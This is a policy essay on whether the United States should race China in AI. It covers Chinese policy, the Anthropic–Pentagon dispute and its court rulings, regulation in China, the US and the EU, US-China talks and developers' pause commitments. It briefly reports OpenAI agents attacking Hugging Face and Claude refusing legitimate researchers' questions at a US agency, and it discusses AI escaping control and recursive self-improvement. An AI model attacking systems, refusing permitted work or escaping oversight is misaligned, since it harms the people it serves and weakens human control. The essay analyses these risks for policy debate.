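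The evidence that Beijing puts adoption first is more specific. Its AI+ initiative aims to put AI to work throughout the economy and the state, with a focus on "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Beijing has also been reluctant to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. A government that expected general AI within a year or two, and thought the first to build it would dominate the rest, would be unlikely to turn down better chips. Beijing has publicised court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. Those rulings make adoption less profitable, which suggests that the Party values stability more than speed in either adopting AI or developing general AI.

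Adoption first is therefore the better description of Chinese policy today, but it is a weak basis for predicting what the policy will be in two years. Outsiders can't see a secret programme, and Beijing could change course quickly if it became convinced that an American company was about to succeed.

If Beijing does want to build general AI first, an American slowdown that uses up the lead could be very damaging. If it mainly wants adoption, a few months at the frontier matter less, and the United States has more reason to worry about how its own factories, hospitals and armed forces use the models they already have. Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028 is largely about adoption. In it, Chinese models are a few months behind, but the state puts them to use faster and wins markets in poorer countries with cheap data centres. Building the next American model sooner would do little to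 prevent that. Parrack's proposed slowdown, which would limit research but leave companies free to sell and use AI, would also do little to weaken America in such a contest.

Adoption first is not a harmless aim, however. The police and the army are among the institutions that the Party wants to equip.

### From a lead in models to dominance

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely specify what China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. Bauschard asks whether a supposed advantage works reliably outside a test, can be deployed at scale, defeats the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model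 release. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons in a way the Americans could neither detect nor recover from would meet these criteria, but moving up one place on a leaderboard would not.

How long an advantage lasts depends on manufacturing as well as on the model. Let *G* be the lead in months, *a* the time the leader needs to turn a new ability into working equipment, and *b* the time the rival needs. The leader then has the equipment to itself for

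*G* + *b* − *a* months.

A hacking tool is software, so *a* and *b* might both be one month, and a seven-month lead would give seven months of exclusive use. Drones need factories, and if the leader took 24 months to build its drones and the rival took 15, the result would be 7 + 15 − 24 = −2. The rival would have drones two months earlier despite having weaker AI. These manufacturing times are invented, but Anthropic accepts the principle when it says that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in intelligence. A short lead in models is thus most valuable for hacking, and military domination with drones would need a much longer lead or better factories.

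Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it gives a "false impression that there is a finish line" after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest. If that is right, a country that fell behind for some months could recover, and *R* would be large, but not large enough to justify racing at any risk.

The same paper also describes locking in an American lead, through a cycle in which the lead attracts allies, customers and talent, which then extend it. The two ideas are compatible if advantages accumulate without producing a decisive moment. But the strongest mechanism Anthropic gives for accumulation is compute, and China is short of chips. By Anthropic's reasoning, a lasting American lead is therefore plausible, but a lasting Chinese one is doubtful unless China solves its chip shortage or steals what it needs.

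A temporary lead could still have permanent effects if a government used it for a successful attack, as Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War implies. This possibility is the best reason to take a short Chinese lead seriously. But an attacker would have to trust a new and largely untested system against a nuclear-armed opponent. The attacker's abilities would also have to far exceed those of a rival only months behind.

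### Whether the danger would reach other countries

Critics of the race argue that what matters is whether China is aggressive, not whether it is authoritarian, because a government can treat its own people badly without threatening anyone else. The distinction is sound, but the worry remains, because state-linked hacking and the sale of surveillance tools already affect people outside China, and Beijing claims Taiwan, which governs itself. Domestic repression also matters morally, even when it threatens no foreigner. But someone whose main concern is Chinese citizens needs to explain how an American lead would help them, since the Party would still have capable models.

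Another objection is that the race might cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy. The report warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to general AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

American statements give them some grounds for this fear. Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic's *2028* calls an overwhelming American advantage a powerful deterrent. Such an advantage could deter an attack once it existed, since attacking a much stronger opponent makes little sense. But the danger is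 greatest while the advantage is forming and Beijing still has a chance to stop it.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 chips is evidence against an imminent attack of this kind, because a government that feared it was running out of time would probably have bought them. The refusal is also evidence against the need for a race, since it is hard to argue that Beijing is too relaxed about general AI to attack but is sprinting to build it first. If American progress changes Beijing's mind, both an attack and a Chinese sprint become more likely.

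The remaining objection applies only to loss of control. If a system escapes its makers, it hardly matters to the rest of the world whether they were Chinese or American. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey their governments. Beall (2025), speaking at the same hearing as Clark, was confident that America could win the commercial race with China, but said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived".

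Amodei says Chinese projects would run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". But in the same essay he treats the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a warning to every frontier developer. American companies do more research on control, so their systems may be somewhat less likely to escape. The Party also has reason to fear a system it cannot control, since it tolerates no independent centre of power. It is hard to say whether that fear would make it stop in time, because officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors. The risk of losing control therefore adds rather little to the political case against China.

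### How the American government came to punish a refusal

In 2023, what the US government would do with frontier AI was mostly hypothetical. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for this work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes them.

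In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons decisions, where a mistake could be so grave. Better models might remove the second objection but not the first.

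On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

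Hegseth had told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, OpenAI hurried to make its own deal with the Department, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. If that account is right, the episode weakens premise 4. Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and had already supplied it to the government, but could not set the terms, because a comparable competitor was available.

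The restrictions had been fragile from the start because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Department used its model. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Al Jazeera, says the American military reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A careful developer that sells to its own government has to trust that government to keep its promises.

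### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it the hearing that the Constitution requires before such a penalty. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions at issue. By the time of the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and relied on the claim that it could not trust the company. The court noted that officials had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the ban and were now discussing its Mythos model, which made no sense if they feared sabotage.

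On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" might compromise a system, whereas the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot alter a model after delivery. The majority also found that the ban resulted from the refused contract term, not from Anthropic's public advocacy.

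The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It noted that the agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, that the company worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that the law there, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

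National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government act against any American supplier whose limits conflict with its needs. A company that wants to restrict how officials use its AI now risks losing its government business.

### Whether American hands are less reliable than in 2023

The dispute does not show that the Department used Claude to spy on Americans or planned to. The Department asked for the freedom to decide within the law, then punished a company that refused. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the underlying principle that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk, even if the supplier intends no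 harm.

This is a serious argument, since voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's *2028* says that responsibility for powerful AI should rest with elected governments. But the principle justifies switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help the Department do. It does not justify trying to cut the company off from every defence contractor, or punishing it for its opinions, as the California court found the government had done.

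The dispute also exposed a weakness in Amodei's position. In his January essay he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out AI surveillance of a country's own population, and wanted new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent it. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic supplies Claude through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. This does not break Amodei's rule, but Anthropic's products could still strengthen autocracy at home. Without the laws he wants, the rule depends on AI companies to uphold it, and the government can replace them.

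Premise 3 depends on the difference between *R* and *D*, so a less trustworthy American government weakens it just as a more trustworthy Chinese one would. In the earlier starting case, where full speed is narrowly better, *D* is 20 (18 after slowing) and *R* is 40. Suppose the risk of misuse by Washington adds 5 to the harm of an American victory, whether or not the developer slows down. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 40 = 26.5 at full speed and 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 40 = 26.4 after slowing, so slowing becomes better. Nobody knows whether 5 is the right figure, but an advocate of racing who was sure of a narrow advantage in 2023 has reason to recalculate.

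### What courts, elections and a free press still do

The best reply is that the two countries still differ in kind. Anthropic criticised the defence secretary in public, sued him and won one of its two cases. Newspapers reported on the negotiations as they happened. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, supporters who filed briefs included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. In November, with the dispute unresolved, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. It is very hard to imagine a Chinese company prospering after publicly refusing the army and taking the defence minister to court. Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, can also elect a president who would drop the demand or a Congress that would write Anthropic's limits into law.

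These remedies are slow. The first full ruling came six months after the ban, and the designation the Washington court upheld is still in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear that case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

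On balance, an American lead still looks safer than a Chinese one, mainly because Americans can discover and reverse their government's abuses. But the margin is smaller than most advocates of an American lead assumed in 2023, when few of them counted misuse by the US government as a risk.

The difference could shrink further as AI improves. If AI frees a dictator from depending on human enforcers, it can free an elected government from them too. Amodei worries about "too few 'fingers on the button'", where a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Officials, soldiers and suppliers who refuse improper orders protect Americans as well, and the US government has just punished a supplier for refusing. The danger remains greater in China because it has fewer such protections.

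War also weakens the protections. The United States was at war with Iran in April when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, and the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The more officials treat competition with China as a war, the more often courts may defer to them, and the less the two governments will differ in how they use AI.

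## Law and agreements as another way to the same end

A law that bound a dangerous rival, or an agreement that the rival kept, could give the same protection as overtaking it. That is why such an alternative was one of the five triggers for slowing down. But a rule can give this protection only if it applies to the actor people fear and lets somebody hold back a dangerous model. Rules that only require companies to publish their plans do much less.

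### China's gate before release

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the country's internet regulator. In practice the filing works as a licence, because companies do not launch until officials accept it. The measures exempt models that are not offered to the public in China, including those a developer uses only internally or supplies only to the army.

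In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published tests for the assessment. Testers need at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of acceptable ones. The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone make a pathogen or a model acting against its operators.

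TC260 covered those dangers elsewhere, in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The 2025 revision describes loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

Since 2023, Chinese officials have been able to refuse the public launch of an AI system, a power US officials still lack. They could extend this power from content to catastrophic risks without a new law, by adding tests to an existing procedure. Even then, it would restrain only Chinese companies, so it could address the fear of careless developers but not the fear of the Chinese Communist Party.

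### American promises and state laws

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models before release, with outside experts taking part, and protect the models' weights. Nobody could penalise them for breaking these promises. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a size that no known model had then reached, and to share the results of their safety tests, but it gave no official the power to stop a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

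States then took over. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million. It may weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes a company's safety commitments enforceable but lets the company decide what they are.

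New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that clause away. Illinois lawmakers have their own frontier AI bill, SB 315. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits.

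One weakness of this approach, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, is that a company can submit one document to satisfy the law and work from another. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any required risk report without much difficulty.

The federal government has mostly tried to prevent state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In September 2026 he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, like the promises of 2023. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have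 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### Three proposals for Congress

At the end of 2026, Congress had three very different ideas before it. Common Dreams (2026) describes all of them.

| Proposal | What it would do | When it would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Industry draft, October | Override certain state AI laws | Only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm |
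| Amodei's five principles, November | Require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a wait before a new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds | If the government judged it unsafe after testing, or if its developer had not met a threshold |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules | Permanently, if it surpassed human intellectual abilities |

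The risk assessments Amodei proposes would come before a company trained an advanced model or used it internally, which would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. He wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the legislation, which is the opposite of the bargain in SB 813.

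The most original of his principles is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared the limit to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

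Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. They would allow four to six generations a year, so development could still go much faster than it does today, especially if each generation were a large step. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait. The proposal would prevent a runaway loop, but whether it slowed the field from its present pace would depend on the thresholds in its fifth principle, which work only if somebody can measure safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can yet judge a model's future dangers reliably, and they fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval.

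Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects from the other side. He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't address how to make officials trustworthy. He also fears that the largest companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The government's treatment of Anthropic this year makes the first worry reasonable, since an agency that can block unsafe models could also threaten a company that refuses its demands. Independent testers and courts would reduce that danger but not remove it.

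On the second worry, companies so far appear to have sought weak rules. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported is the October draft, which would have restricted the government's power to block models. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects the company to keep opposing strong laws, though he says he would be glad to be wrong. Amodei has promised to make it one of his priorities to pass as much of his programme as possible. Anthropic's support for a particular bill would be better evidence that he is keeping that promise than another essay would be.

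Binding federal AI law was hardly on the agenda in 2023 and is now a realistic possibility. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so a law remains distant given how fast the technology is moving.

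### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The strongest existing law on catastrophic risk is the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023 and has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons among the risks.

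Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, whether American or Chinese, and the partial exemption for open-weight models does not cover those with systemic risk.

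The EU AI Act has gaps in the areas that matter most to the worse-hands argument. It excludes military and national security uses. It mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so a developer can keep its strongest model in-house or sell it elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. The Commission also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Distillation makes the Act's computation threshold less reliable, although the Commission can also designate models below it.

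It is too early to know whether the Commission would use these powers against a leading company. But they give Europe's democracies a way to bind Chinese developers that want European customers, though European law cannot stop those developers from building a model for use at home.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggested that competing firms might sustain a slower pace if the danger were high enough. In the United States, they would have to do so without an explicit agreement or find a legal exemption, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If rivals jointly held back better products, a court could treat this like a cartel's agreement to limit output.

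Good intentions may not protect a pact to slow AI from antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers, accusing them of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers competing on price might do unsafe work. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and left that judgement to Congress. A pact to slow AI would rest on almost the same reasoning as the engineers' ban.

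Under antitrust law, each company may still decide to slow down without agreeing with the others to do so, and companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Defense Production Act, under which Hegseth threatened Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protects those who take part from antitrust claims. So antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact, but a willing government could remove it. Companies cannot fairly claim that antitrust law makes a slowdown impossible unless they have asked for that protection.

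### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2023, the US and Chinese governments had no regular dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first concrete proposal for handling AI accidents on 20 September 2026, when he suggested an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Four days later, before his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out new guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that Beijing did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

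The summit produced two modest steps, an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but do not mention limits on developing or releasing models. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

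The dialogue has since gained some substance. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September. The governments scheduled the next for 27 November, with preparations handled through their existing trade talks, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. Using the trade talks gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but it could also turn safety into leverage in disputes over tariffs and chips.

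Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, and they have yet to decide what counts as a major military action, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. A rule about who authorises an attack would also not slow the development of stronger models.

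On 20 November Trump went further, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence, his term for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement was still a large change from September. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

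Beijing supports AI safety in its public statements but has not accepted the American idea of pacing. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Amodei wants Washington to seek co-operation with China on safety while keeping the export controls. To Beijing, this can look like a competitor proposing joint restraint while also hindering China's progress.

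The two aims are compatible, since the US and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while restricting trade in military technology. But a joint slowdown that left each side's position unchanged would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return. The obvious concession is easier access to chips, which would shrink the lead that makes a slowdown safe for America. China's own fear of losing control of AI would lead it to accept a smaller concession.

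A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China already has a procedure for this, and American companies already test their models before release. Each government could enforce common standards on its own companies without either side giving up chips or ambitions.

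The Cold War offers a rough guide to how long the larger step could take. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens. That is sensible advice, but a lead of about seven months leaves little time to develop the habit.

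### Checking that the other side complies

A treaty that nobody can verify may put the side that obeys it at a disadvantage. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it in 1972.

Large AI training runs are easier to detect than pathogens, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly record a trace of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and check whether the traces match the training runs the developer has declared. A modest sample would be enough. If an undeclared run used 1 per cent of the chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 300 would be

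1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The difficulty is chips that inspectors do not know about, such as smuggled ones and those Huawei makes in China. The Chip Security Act, one of the three export control bills Amodei supports, would require advanced American chips to have a way of confirming their location. The same mechanism could later help inspectors find chips covered by a treaty, though China would have to accept what it now regards as American surveillance.

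Verifying Amodei's waiting period would require seeing how a company works from the inside, because inspectors could not tell from the number of chips in use whether a new model had written the code for its successor. Embedded evaluators could do this in America, although Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given theirs the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. It is hard to imagine Alibaba admitting American evaluators, or Anthropic admitting Chinese ones. A treaty could therefore limit the largest training runs long before it could limit the use of AI in research.

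Verification does not have to be perfect. If American companies halted under an agreement while China secretly continued, their lead would shrink just as it would if they had halted alone. By the earlier estimate for a seven-month lead, inspectors would have between four and eight months to catch the cheating before the lead fell below three months. That is a reasonable time to notice a large data centre, but perhaps not a gradual improvement in methods. The estimate also assumes that American companies could immediately resume at full speed.

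### "But China" as an argument against rules

Opponents of these laws often reply that China would not follow them. Trump has repeatedly said that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. Freedom Bunker's article mocks Amodei's speed limit by saying that China will surely adopt one too. Amodei has made a version of this argument himself. In September he wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in November the first reason he gave for considering a pause infeasible was the danger of authoritarian states building it.

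The strength of the reply depends on the rule. Safety reports, outside audits, incident reporting and liability for carelessness take little time away from research, so they are very unlikely to erase America's seven-month lead. China has rules too, since its companies already need approval before a public launch.

A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would slow companies more. Suppose a company develops two new models a year and loses the whole wait each time, which overstates the delay because researchers would keep working with older models. It would fall behind by four to six months a year. If China did not slow down at all, America could accept a delay of four months, so the law could run for eight to 12 months before China had to accept something similar. The objection is a good reason to review such a law every year and to negotiate in the meantime, but it does not show that the law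 should never take effect.

The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence that bound only Americans, since China could eventually build what America had given up. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the bill with Representative Greg Casar, compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. The comparison holds if the danger is that no one can control such a system, because a Chinese one would then be no more use to Beijing than to anybody else. But if a government could control it and use it against others, America would be exposed without an agreement that also bound China.

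Some people who once stressed the AI race now put more weight on the danger. Alexandr Wang, who called the American position precarious in 2023 and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, cited the essay in calling for a pause before 2027.

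Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The answer would help show how much the objection depends on China. Amodei has also rejected a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely, and both reasons would remain if China agreed to stop. A treaty would remove his reason for limiting a slowdown to the length of the lead, but what he has written so far suggests it would not persuade him to stop.

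### Whose hands the rules can reach

Law already provides part of an alternative to racing careless American companies. States require disclosure, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. A federal power to stop a dangerous model before its developer uses it internally is only a proposal, but American voters and companies can influence whether Congress adopts it. Instead of trying to outrun a less careful competitor in California, a developer can therefore support such a law and accept that it would also apply to itself.

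Beijing has the legal means to restrain careless Chinese companies but has not yet directed its assessments at catastrophic risk. Common standards for testing before release may follow, because both governments have put the subject on their agenda. Criminals will benefit from the best open-weight models regardless of any laws on their use, so only rules on publishing weights would restrain them. None of the laws described here bans publication outright.

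No law can protect other countries from the Chinese government. That would take an agreement with Beijing, and so far the United States and China have agreed only to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, without putting it in writing, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Someone who accepts the other premises of the case for an American lead over the Party can therefore still make that case. But the same person has a reason to want the talks to succeed, and to oppose using the lack of a treaty as an argument against negotiating one.

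## The conditions for slowing down that developers have stated

Some developers have written down when they would slow down, stop or give way without a law or treaty forcing them to. These statements are a good test of the worse-hands argument, because a company that builds dangerous technology only to keep it from worse hands should be able to say what would make building it unnecessary.

### What OpenAI has promised about rivals

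In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company wanted to avoid a race in the late stages of development that left no time for safety. It planned to settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

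Anthropic is the obvious candidate. In late November 2026 its best model led Artificial Analysis's index, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had graded it above OpenAI on safety. But nobody can show that it will probably build AGI by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the danger is very high, has put the chance of AI that surpasses people at almost everything within three years at about 25 per cent. OpenAI could also reply that it is too close to Anthropic for either company to count as first, or that Anthropic is not safety-conscious enough. The reviewers gave Anthropic a D+ for its plans to control much stronger AI, but OpenAI got the same grade, which would weaken that second reply.

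OpenAI alone decides whether the clause applies, and the clause has had no visible effect. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, OpenAI reportedly hurried to make its own deal.

Under the 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the release has changed the risk and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

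For hacking, a rival's release may already meet the clause's first condition. Z.ai has published GLM-5.3, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its refusals. But Epoch AI puts that model six to seven months behind the leaders, so it makes OpenAI's safeguards redundant only on models of about that age. OpenAI's newest models can do things that no downloadable model can, so weakening their safeguards would add to the danger. Read strictly, the clause gives OpenAI very little room to relax safeguards on its frontier models.

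### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic came closest to an unconditional promise, since its original policy of September 2023 applied whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

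*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The piece is a personal defence of the current policy by an insider who takes "significant responsibility" for the change. The writer concedes that readers could easily mistake the old policy for a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

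Anthropic dropped the promise soon after it became harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The timing does not prove that the company dropped the promise to avoid having to keep it, but it does show that the promise had barely been tested.

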